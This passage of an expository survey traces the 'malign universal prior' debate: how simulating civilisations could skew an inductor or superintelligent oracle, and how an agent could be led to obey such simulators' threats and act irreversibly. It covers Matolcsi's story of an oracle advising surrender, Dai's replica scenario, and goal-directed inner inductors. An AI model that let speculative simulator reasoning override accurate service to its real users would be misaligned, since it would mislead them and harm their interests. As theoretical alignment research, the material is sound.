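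The critic pointed out that chess programs face a similar regress, because each player has to think about what the other is thinking. Some programs model both sides as moving at random beyond a certain depth, and they still play well. This works partly because winning and losing mean the same thing at every depth, so even a crude guess about the distant future is somewhat informative.

Manipulation may be less stable across levels. Suppose the lowest level contains no agents, so its users trust their inductor. The agents one level up see this and prepare to manipulate the inductor. If the users at that level foresee the manipulation and stop relying on their inductor, the agents at the next level have nobody to influence and don't try. Users at that level can then trust their inductor again. If every level reasons like this, the prior alternates between malign and harmless, and whether it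 is malign at the top level depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. More cautious agents might settle on a probability instead, but nobody in the exchange worked out a model to determine which happens.

The critic also suggested giving every program a reflective oracle, the idealised device that Christiano had discussed with Wentworth. Christiano had said in 2021 that in a universe with such oracles one could talk literally about simulations. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering randomly where necessary. For example, if a program queries the oracle for its own next output and then prints the opposite of the answer, the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability.

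A sceptical commenter thought this would ruin the agents' messages, because if what they write depends on the oracle's forecast, the forecast might be random noise. The critic replied that agents could have $2^{100}$ possible actions of which only two are consistent with the forecast, in which case the oracle would have provided 99 bits of information. The critic added that in an ordinary competitive game, an equilibrium can narrow down what the players will do even though each player's choice depends on the other's. The sceptic accepted this. But when several outcomes are consistent, the oracle's definition doesn't determine which one it will pick. The sceptic asked for a formal model, but the thread doesn't contain one.

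Another difficulty with this approach, as nostalgebraist noted, is that once the programs have access to an oracle, the sum over them is no longer the universal prior, so a proof that manipulation works there would be about a different prior. The critic also proposed a computable version, with a finite set of programs that all halt, some of which contain clever agents. The 200-bit inductor above is close to this, and its result depends on the limits one chooses.

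### Who is left to deceive

One respondent accepted most of nostalgebraist's criticism but preferred to call the hypothetical confused rather than the argument wrong. On this view, whether an uncomputable prior is malign depends on how someone got access to it, what sort of approximation it is, and how much anyone else cares about that person's decisions.

Another commenter gave a specific example of the user, an AI with a module that estimates which universe the AI is in. The module may be very sophisticated, but the AI acts on its estimates without considering that someone might have manipulated them. Nobody in this version has to compute the prior. The agents only need to know that the module gives simpler universes higher probability and that the AI will trust it.

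nostalgebraist asked why anyone would take advantage of this. In this version, the agents and the users are all inhabitants of programs trying to work out which program they are in. By manipulating others, the agents would be spending resources to create the kind of multiverse in which beings like themselves get deceived. If they all reason alike, they do better if none of them does it.

The commenter answered that some users may reason differently, and that there could be whole worlds of powerful but naive agents that give in to any threat they can imagine. The commenter agreed that without such agents, probably nobody manipulates the prior, because everyone knows about the danger and avoids relying on the prior. nostalgebraist thought everyone might instead trust the prior without anyone abusing that trust, and the commenter conceded the point. nostalgebraist said that this version of the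 argument, unlike the standard presentations, made sense and seemed basically right, with only the details left to argue about.

How stable such a truce would be depends on how users of the prior make their predictions. An inductor that runs programs would count every civilisation that broke the truce, and if one in a thousand did, the manipulators would lose only about 10 bits of weight. As nostalgebraist pointed out, an inductor that reasons only about what civilisations do in general might miss these exceptions, in which case a civilisation that broke the truce alone would gain nothing.

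## Versions that do not rest on Solomonoff induction, 2024 onward

Three months after nostalgebraist's question, David Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) made the argument without the universal prior. This version requires only that the AI take seriously the idea that it is in a simulation. Kosoy had already said that the danger had little to do with Solomonoff induction, and Matolcsi thought little of his version was new, since readers could piece it together from scattered comments. But several commenters found it easier to follow than the earlier versions.

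### The oracle's advice

In the story, humanity has built a superintelligent oracle that honestly predicts the consequences of a decision. This oracle is an ordinary AI, unlike the devices in the previous section, which answer uncomputable questions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory, and people can go to war or give in. For each option, they ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis.

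By any normal calculation, the humans would win the war and the president would be glad of it. But the oracle predicts more approval for giving in. Its reasoning depends on six premises:

1. Decisions this important are rare in base reality, the world that nobody is simulating.
2. A simulation that contains only the oracle and its inputs takes few resources, so an advanced civilisation could run millions of them for every real decision.
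3. The oracle can't tell from the inside which case it is in, so it concludes that it is probably in a simulation.
4. Some civilisations run such simulations to influence oracles in base reality, which will expect whatever the simulators usually do.
5. The oracle can work out something about what the simulators want. In the story, the aliens' values are more common across the multiverse than human values, so the simulators probably favour the aliens.
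6. The simulators therefore show the oracle an approving president if it advises giving in, and a disapproving one if it advises war.

The humans then act on the forecast. If they are in base reality, they give up territory for an approval that never comes.

The oracle doesn't have to be nearly certain that it is in a simulation. Suppose that in base reality the president would approve of war with probability 90% and of giving in with probability 40%, and that the oracle assigns probability $s$ to being in a simulation of this kind. It then predicts approval with probability

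$$0.9(1-s)\ \text{for war},\qquad 0.4(1-s)+s\ \text{for giving in}.$$

The two are equal at $s=1/3$. Above that, the oracle favours giving in. If there were a million simulations for every real decision, $s$ would be very close to 1.

### Premises dropped and added

This version does not need most of Christiano's premises about program length. It no longer matters how many bits it takes to locate a camera, whether tiny Turing machines contain life, or whether a civilisation can find a simple output channel. The simulators can live in a universe like ours and run more simulations. The rival program without agents no longer matters either, because nobody is comparing programs. In a footnote, Matolcsi calls the old questions about Turing machines and uncomputability basically irrelevant, because the oracle needs only reasonable guesses about what is out there.

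The argument still requires that some civilisations want to influence others and that they concentrate on important decisions. It also keeps the treacherous turn in a new form, where the simulators intervene after the oracle has answered.

The new version adds the assumption that an agent should give equal probability to every copy of itself that it can't rule out. It also needs the simulations to be convincing and take few resources to run, which one commenter doubted. The fifth premise is also new. In the 2016 argument, the consequentialists wrote the false bits themselves, so an inductor that ran their program would print those bits without anyone having to guess what they wanted. Matolcsi's oracle runs no such program, and it changes its forecast only if it can predict what its simulators want.

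### Bringing the universal prior back

Counting copies works only if their number is finite. An infinite universe may contain infinitely many real oracles and infinitely many simulated ones, in which case the ratio between them is undefined. One common answer is to assign every moment in every universe a weight, with the weights summing to one. Computable universes with shorter descriptions get more weight, as do moments that take fewer bits to locate within their universe. Matolcsi understands Solomonoff induction as this weighting, restricted to the moments that match one's observations so far.

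Simulators can then gain weight either by running many copies or by running one copy in a place that is easy to describe. Running a trillion copies gains them about 40 bits, the same as running one copy in a place that takes 40 fewer bits to locate. In Christiano's argument, civilisations look for places that are easy to describe. In Matolcsi's, they run more copies, and Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same.

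He finds it natural to give simple universes more weight, but calls the weighting of moments "very wacky". A friend who accepts it once told him that humanity must have done its souls a great benefit by creating the hottest object in the known universe, since people near a conspicuous event are easier to point to. (A commenter replied that some cosmic rays have at least 100,000 times the energy of particles in the Large Hadron Collider.)

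### Can the oracle know what its simulators want?

Most objections in the comments were to the fifth premise. One commenter compared the story to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens astronomical harm if you refuse. The commenter argued that with no evidence about who is running the simulation, obeying is as likely to bring punishment as reward. Another argued that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any observation, so being in a simulation reveals nothing about the simulators' values. Civilisations with almost any goal would want more computing power, so having enough to run simulations doesn't narrow down the goal either.

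Matolcsi answered that the simulators share at least one interest. Whatever their values, they would all like us to hand power to an AI that estimates the distribution of simulators' values and serves it. He also expected a superintelligent AI to learn a little about that distribution, perhaps by running its own simulations, and said that any information at all would be enough.

In the example above, he is nearly right. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real decision, and that some simulators reward war and others reward giving in. The real world favours war by 50 percentage points but has a millionth of the probability. The oracle therefore changes its advice if it expects the share of simulators who reward giving in to exceed the share who reward war by more than one in two million. That difference is tiny, but the oracle still needs a reason to expect it in one direction,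 and it may have none for a particular treaty between two particular species.

Other commenters blamed the oracle. One called it defective because it performs well in simulations and terribly in the only world where its users are real. Another suggested designing it to give accurate answers to its makers in base reality, regardless of how well it did elsewhere. Matolcsi denied that the oracle in the story makes an elementary mistake. He said that most beings like it really are in simulations, and that it honestly reports what it expects to observe. He agreed that training wouldn't produce such an oracle, and thought the argument had little relevance in the near term.

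The proposed design would work if engineers could specify it. But a predictor that learns only from its inputs, such as the universal prior, has no data that identifies base reality, so the designers would need another way to specify which world they mean.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student who works on the theory of AIXI, commented that the argument was too informal to believe. He thought people easily miscalculate description lengths when they rely on intuition. Still, he liked Matolcsi's version because it made clear that no essential part of the original rested on a reliable calculation.

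Wyeth made a longer case in *Responses to ~all criticisms of AIXI* (January 2025). He imagined a universe, Predictoria, that uses the universal prior, and another, Adversaria, that tries to influence it. An inductor in Predictoria gives weight to Adversaria only as an explanation of its own data, so it must be considering whether it is inside a simulation that Adversaria runs. To Wyeth, this seemed to make the ordinary explanation longer without explaining anything more. The inductor would also have to guess how the simulation would depart from normal physics, and different simulators might intervene in different ways. His main complaint was that nobody had proved anything: "please I am begging you to prove theorems."

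Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, replied with an example in which the extra length nearly vanishes. Predictoria and Adversaria have the same laws of physics, $P$, and differ only in their starting conditions. Adversaria has colonised its universe and builds a trillion physical replicas of Predictoria, with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The lengths of the two explanations are then roughly

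$$K(P)+K(\text{start of Predictoria}\mid P)+K(\text{location of the planet})$$

$$K(P)+K(\text{start of Adversaria}\mid P)+K(\text{location of a replica}),$$

where $K$ is description length and the bar means "given". The laws cancel. The nanobots and the plan add nothing, because they arise as Adversaria's history unfolds. So each replica has about as much weight as the original, and there are a trillion of them. Dai assumed that civilisations like Predictoria fairly often turn into civilisations like Adversaria. If only one in a thousand did, the replicas would lose 10 bits of the 40 they gain from their number.

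This is close to Matolcsi's version, in which the simulators live in a universe like ours and make up for that by running many copies. Wyeth later argued that a civilisation that runs a trillion simulations doesn't get a trillion times the prior weight of one that runs a single simulation. The single simulation might be in a place that is easy to describe, in which case the extra copies would add little.

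### Reusing the simulations

If Predictoria's real inhabitants see nothing unusual at an important moment, they can rule out every replica in which an intervention made something unusual happen then. Dai suggested that simulators could compensate by stopping each replica a while after its intervention and using the computing power for a new one. The new replica would copy Predictoria's history up to the present, including the absence of any intervention, and diverge from it later. The replicas' combined weight would then not shrink relative to that of the real Predictoria, however long its people watched.

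For example, suppose Adversaria can run 1000 replicas at a time, and each intervenes at a different one of the next 1000 important moments. After 500 of those moments pass uneventfully, only 500 replicas still match what Predictoria has seen. If Adversaria restarts the other 500 from an untouched copy of the history, all 1000 match again.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth replied that each explanation must also specify when the intervention comes. The moments that are easy to specify grow rarer with time, because there are few short descriptions. Fewer than $2^{20}$ moments, about a million, can have descriptions under 20 bits, so at most one in a million moments in a stream of a trillion has such a description. Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind, but that may take a long time. He accepted that fear of Adversaria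 could influence people for many years, particularly around important decisions.

The universal prior gives a firmer limit because it fixes every program's weight before any data arrive, so the restarted replicas are already counted. Each time the inductor gives an intervention at least even odds and nothing happens, it rules out explanations holding at least half of the remaining weight. If the replicas begin with a trillion times the weight of the real Predictoria, this can happen at most 39 times, since $2^{40}$ is more than a trillion. If the inductor gives each intervention a 1% chance instead, it can be wrong this way about 2,700 times. Reusing computing power gives the replicas more initial weight and spreads it over later moments, but it can't keep their weight constant forever if they continue to intervene.

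This protection comes from treating the data as one long stream. Matolcsi's oracle recounts the copies at each moment, so simulators who run a million new copies for every decision can keep the odds at a million to one indefinitely.

### A prior that leaves out the predictor

Wyeth had thought that the universal prior handles evidence properly, so if it gives serious weight to simulators, we should too, and this involves no attack. Veedrac had defended the prior in a similar way in 2020. Conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, especially with Sam Eisenstat, changed Wyeth's mind.

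Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe. A reasoner who knows this can assume that its data come from somewhere near a reasoner. The universal prior does not include this assumption, so a hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain rather than from inside a star or a cloud of dust. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision makers, so the hypothesis that they chose the data stream does not need most of those bits.

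This is the same anthropic update, but Wyeth traces it to a mistake in the prior, which makes it harder to argue that the inductor is only following the evidence.

Wyeth compares the inductor's reasoning to an argument for God that a believer in immaterial minds might give. The believer reasons that you were unlikely to be a thinking being rather than a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. The believer concludes that you should find out what this being wants, in case it overturns the natural order to punish you. Wyeth thinks Solomonoff induction takes such an argument more seriously than we should.

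The diagnosis doesn't solve the problem. The early follow-up to Christiano's post had already considered a naturalized inductor, which does expect to be a physical object, and found that aliens could still outnumber it with copies. Dai's replicas pose the same kind of threat, because the inductors in them are also physical objects.

### What Adversaria would still have to do

Wyeth now considered the argument not obviously wrong, but he listed many conditions that the two universes must meet. Adversaria must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve there. Writing a definition of intelligence into the program would not get around this, because the program could then use the definition to find the predictor in Predictoria directly, which would be shorter than going through Adversaria. Cohen had made a similar point in 2021 with his direct program.

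The life must also evolve fairly quickly because, as Abram Demski pointed out to Wyeth, a location very late in Adversaria's history may take too many bits to specify. Having the program start reading once intelligent life appears instead would again require a definition of intelligence. The trigger sequence that Mikulik's reader proposed in 2018 avoids this, since the program doesn't have to specify who wrote it.

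Adversaria's inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspected is a philosophical mistake. They need a lot of computing power, and they may have to coordinate with other would-be manipulators whom they can't fully model. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and its people must be able to reason about Adversaria. Even if all this holds, Wyeth saw no drastic initial advantage for Adversaria, and he expected Adversaria's weight to fall over time. He guessed that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

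The need for large amounts of computing power excludes many universes, but if one in a thousand has enough, the penalty is only a few bits. The need for a motive is a more serious demand because, if Wyeth is right about the mistake, more advanced civilisations would be less likely to make it.

### Does an error bound survive the cut-offs?

Any machine we could build would use an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and Wyeth left open whether the argument applies to such approximations. A commenter on Wyeth's post suggested reasoning about a computable version that gives equal weight to every program of a fixed length $N$ and runs each for at most $T$ steps, like the 200-bit inductor in the previous section. The original error bound then has a direct counterpart. If a predictor $P$ fits within these limits and takes $K$ bits to specify, the inductor's log score over the whole stream is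 at most about $K$ bits worse than that of $P$.

The commenter saw this bound as a reason to trust the inductor. A critic answered that programs with goals of their own also predict very well on average, and can choose when to be wrong. The critic offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound would exclude such programs. The commenter pointed to the proof, but the critic already knew a similar proof and said that these programs "exist well below the bound".

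A small example shows that the critic is right. Suppose the best honest predictor takes 500 bits and a manipulator takes 480, so the manipulator has about a million times the weight. Both match the data for a year. Then, at an important decision, the manipulator outputs the wrong bit. The inductor had given the correct bit a probability of about one in a million, so it loses 20 bits of log score, and it discards the manipulator as soon as it sees the correct bit. The bound allows a total loss of 500 bits, enough for 25 errors of this size, so it limits how often manipulators can succeed but does not rule out any particular success. Like the original bound, it also does not cover decisions without feedback.

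The limit on running time is more effective, because a low enough limit excludes every program that contains life. But the critic pointed out that such a limit will usually also exclude our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to run. The inductor would then have to replace the intended generator with something faster. The critic thought it might find an efficient induction algorithm with a better prior and, possibly, goals. The commenter doubted this, because a program that runs an inductor that in turn runs $P$ should be longer than $P$ alone.

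That depends on how well the original language suits the world. Suppose $P$ takes 10,000 bits in that language. An inner inductor takes 1000 bits to specify, and under its better prior it loses only 8000 bits of log score while learning to predict as well as $P$. Its total is 9000 bits, so it ends up with more weight than $P$. If its prior were no better than the original, its total would be 11,000 bits and it would end up with less weight. In the first case, the cut-offs might leave the inductor relying on an agent even though no program contains a simulated civilisation.

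### Obeying a threat without testing it

The bound also applies only to predictions that are tested against data, and an agent's actions partly determine which predictions those are. Wyeth later added a note to his defence of AIXI that calls the malignity argument plausible, though "an unnecessarily complicated example" of how bad priors can prevent exploration. He was referring to the result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that some choices of reference machine make AIXI repeat one action forever. The agent expects disaster if it does anything else, so it never tests that expectation, even though its predictions about what it does observe can all be correct.

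A threat from simulators could work in the same way. Wyeth noted in the comments on his post that an agent soon learns a promise was empty when it does what the simulators want and gets no reward. An agent that obeys a threat never sees whether the simulators would have carried it out, so threats may stay credible for longer.

### Probability or value

Matolcsi thought the biggest mistake in his story was that people had asked the oracle for a probability, which leaves out how much the decision affects in each case. It affects large parts of the universe if made in base reality, but almost nothing if made in a small simulation. Suppose there are a million simulations for every real decision, but the real one affects a trillion times as much as each of them. The real case then matters a million times as much as all the simulations together, so the right advice is to fight. Christiano had favoured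 the same kind of remedy, weighing cases by their stakes, in his exchange with Kosoy.

Matolcsi applied this to himself and thought it quite likely that he was in a short simulation, run to see how people write about the simulation hypothesis, which might end when he finished writing. But he would not have bet $100 on it, because money is worth little in a simulation that is about to stop. If the simulators offered rewards outside the simulation, he would consider that a fair deal and take the offer into account.

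Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that expected values also need a prior over worlds, and that the prior is "the cursed part". Matolcsi thought there might be an objective measure of how real each world is, in which case simulators could distort probabilities but not expected values. Ngo thought choosing a prior is more like choosing values, though mathematical facts might make some choices more natural.

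The same dispute arose in the comments on Wyeth's post. One commenter suspected that the problem lay in decision theory. If an agent refused to do what simulators want whenever they simulate it only because they expect it to give in, they would have no reason to try. Someone replied that an agent needs beliefs before it can apply any decision theory, and that to the agent, malign hypotheses look like ordinary beliefs about the world.

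The commenter tried to make this precise. Let $O$ be the agent's observations, $q$ the real world and $q_M$ a world in which an agent $M$ simulates all of those observations to gain influence. Then $M$ is malign if

$$p(q\mid O)<p(q_M\mid O).$$

The commenter argued that if the agent's policy ignores $M$, then $M$ has nothing to gain, so the probability on the right falls to zero. The critic asked what it means for an agent to ignore something that its own model of the world predicts, and the commenter couldn't formalise that step in a comment. The inequality is a clear definition, but the claim that the probability falls to zero holds only if every possible $M$ foresees the refusal and responds to it. If one in a thousand simulated the agent anyway, the right-hand side would fall by about 10 bits.

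Another commenter described a malign prior as one that leads an agent to accept a bad trade. Simulators who promise a reward are offering a fair exchange if the prior weights universes correctly, but if it gives too much weight to slightly simpler universes, their inhabitants can persuade the agent to give up most of its own universe for a small share of theirs. Wyeth answered that an agent who considers only the causal effects of its actions will give something up only in the universe it believes it is in, and that experience should correct a mistaken belief. The commenter replied that such an agent will still obey if it thinks 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience, and that it may do something irreversible before it notices that no reward is coming.

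Weighing consequences therefore helps against simulators who run many small simulations, because each one matters little, but not against an error in the prior. If the prior overrates a universe by 10 bits, that universe's probability is too large by a factor of 1024, and so is its contribution to every expected value. The commenter agreed with Wyeth that none of this was likely in practice, but for a different reason: the first superintelligent systems would reason with rough common sense, as people do, and would formalise their beliefs only after thinking about problems like this one.

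### Work since April 2025

The formal work closest to Wyeth's diagnosis is about agents that are part of the world they predict. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Wyeth and Hutter, studies the most direct way to turn AIXI into such an agent, which is to use the universal distribution to predict AIXI's own actions as well as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter give both positive and negative results.

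*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats each hypothesis as a whole universe containing both a policy for the agent and an environment. It argues that under a Solomonoff prior over these universes, the policy and the environment are never independent in the agent's beliefs. This is a partial step towards a prior that represents the predictor. But a simulated agent is also part of a universe, so representing the predictor doesn't by itself determine whether Adversaria or the real Predictoria gets more weight.

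Matolcsi returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Probabilities are not the right concept*. He argues that we seem to live in the crucial millennium in which a species either spreads to other planets or dies, and that biological minds in such periods use hardly any of the universe's usable energy. But a mature civilisation might capture a large fraction of that energy. He says that if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it uses a billionth of the energy it captures to simulate minds like ours, the simulated minds vastly outnumber the real ones.

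A rough calculation supports him. Eight billion people at 100 watts each use about $2\times10^{-15}$ of the Sun's output, and a thousand years is a ten-millionth of the Sun's lifetime. Multiplying these gives $2\times10^{-22}$ of the Sun's lifetime energy output, while a billionth of a billionth is $10^{-18}$, or 5000 times as much. The calculation assumes that a civilisation captures nearly all the energy and that a simulated mind uses as much as a biological one. It also generously assumes that every star has a population like ours. But it shows only that simulated minds may be common. It gives no reason to think that their simulators want to influence anyone, and no indication of the direction in which they would.

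Matolcsi concludes that malignity affects every formal prior he can think of and is one reason not to define probabilities by such a prior. For everyday questions, he still uses probabilities but assumes he is not in a simulation. For questions about simulations, he prefers to ask what action someone has to choose.

A commenter on this post questioned an assumption that both sides had made since 2016, that the shortest program for someone's data describes a world and points to a place in it. Suppose you save everything you see to a hard drive and send the file to an inductor in another universe. A program that locates the drive and prints zeros once the file ends may be shorter than one that predicts what you will see next. Matolcsi defended the assumption by arguing that a program could define temperature, find the coldest spot in the history of the universe, which he believes is in a human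 laboratory, and locate him by his distance from it in years and kilometres. He added that the malign program has the same form, because it describes the simulators' world and points to something in it.

The commenter still guessed that some shorter program looks more like a clever reasoner thinking about which bits come next, but had no example. If such a program exists, the estimates by Xu, Cohen and Christiano all compare programs that are longer than necessary, and whether the prior is malign would depend on whether the reasoner has goals.
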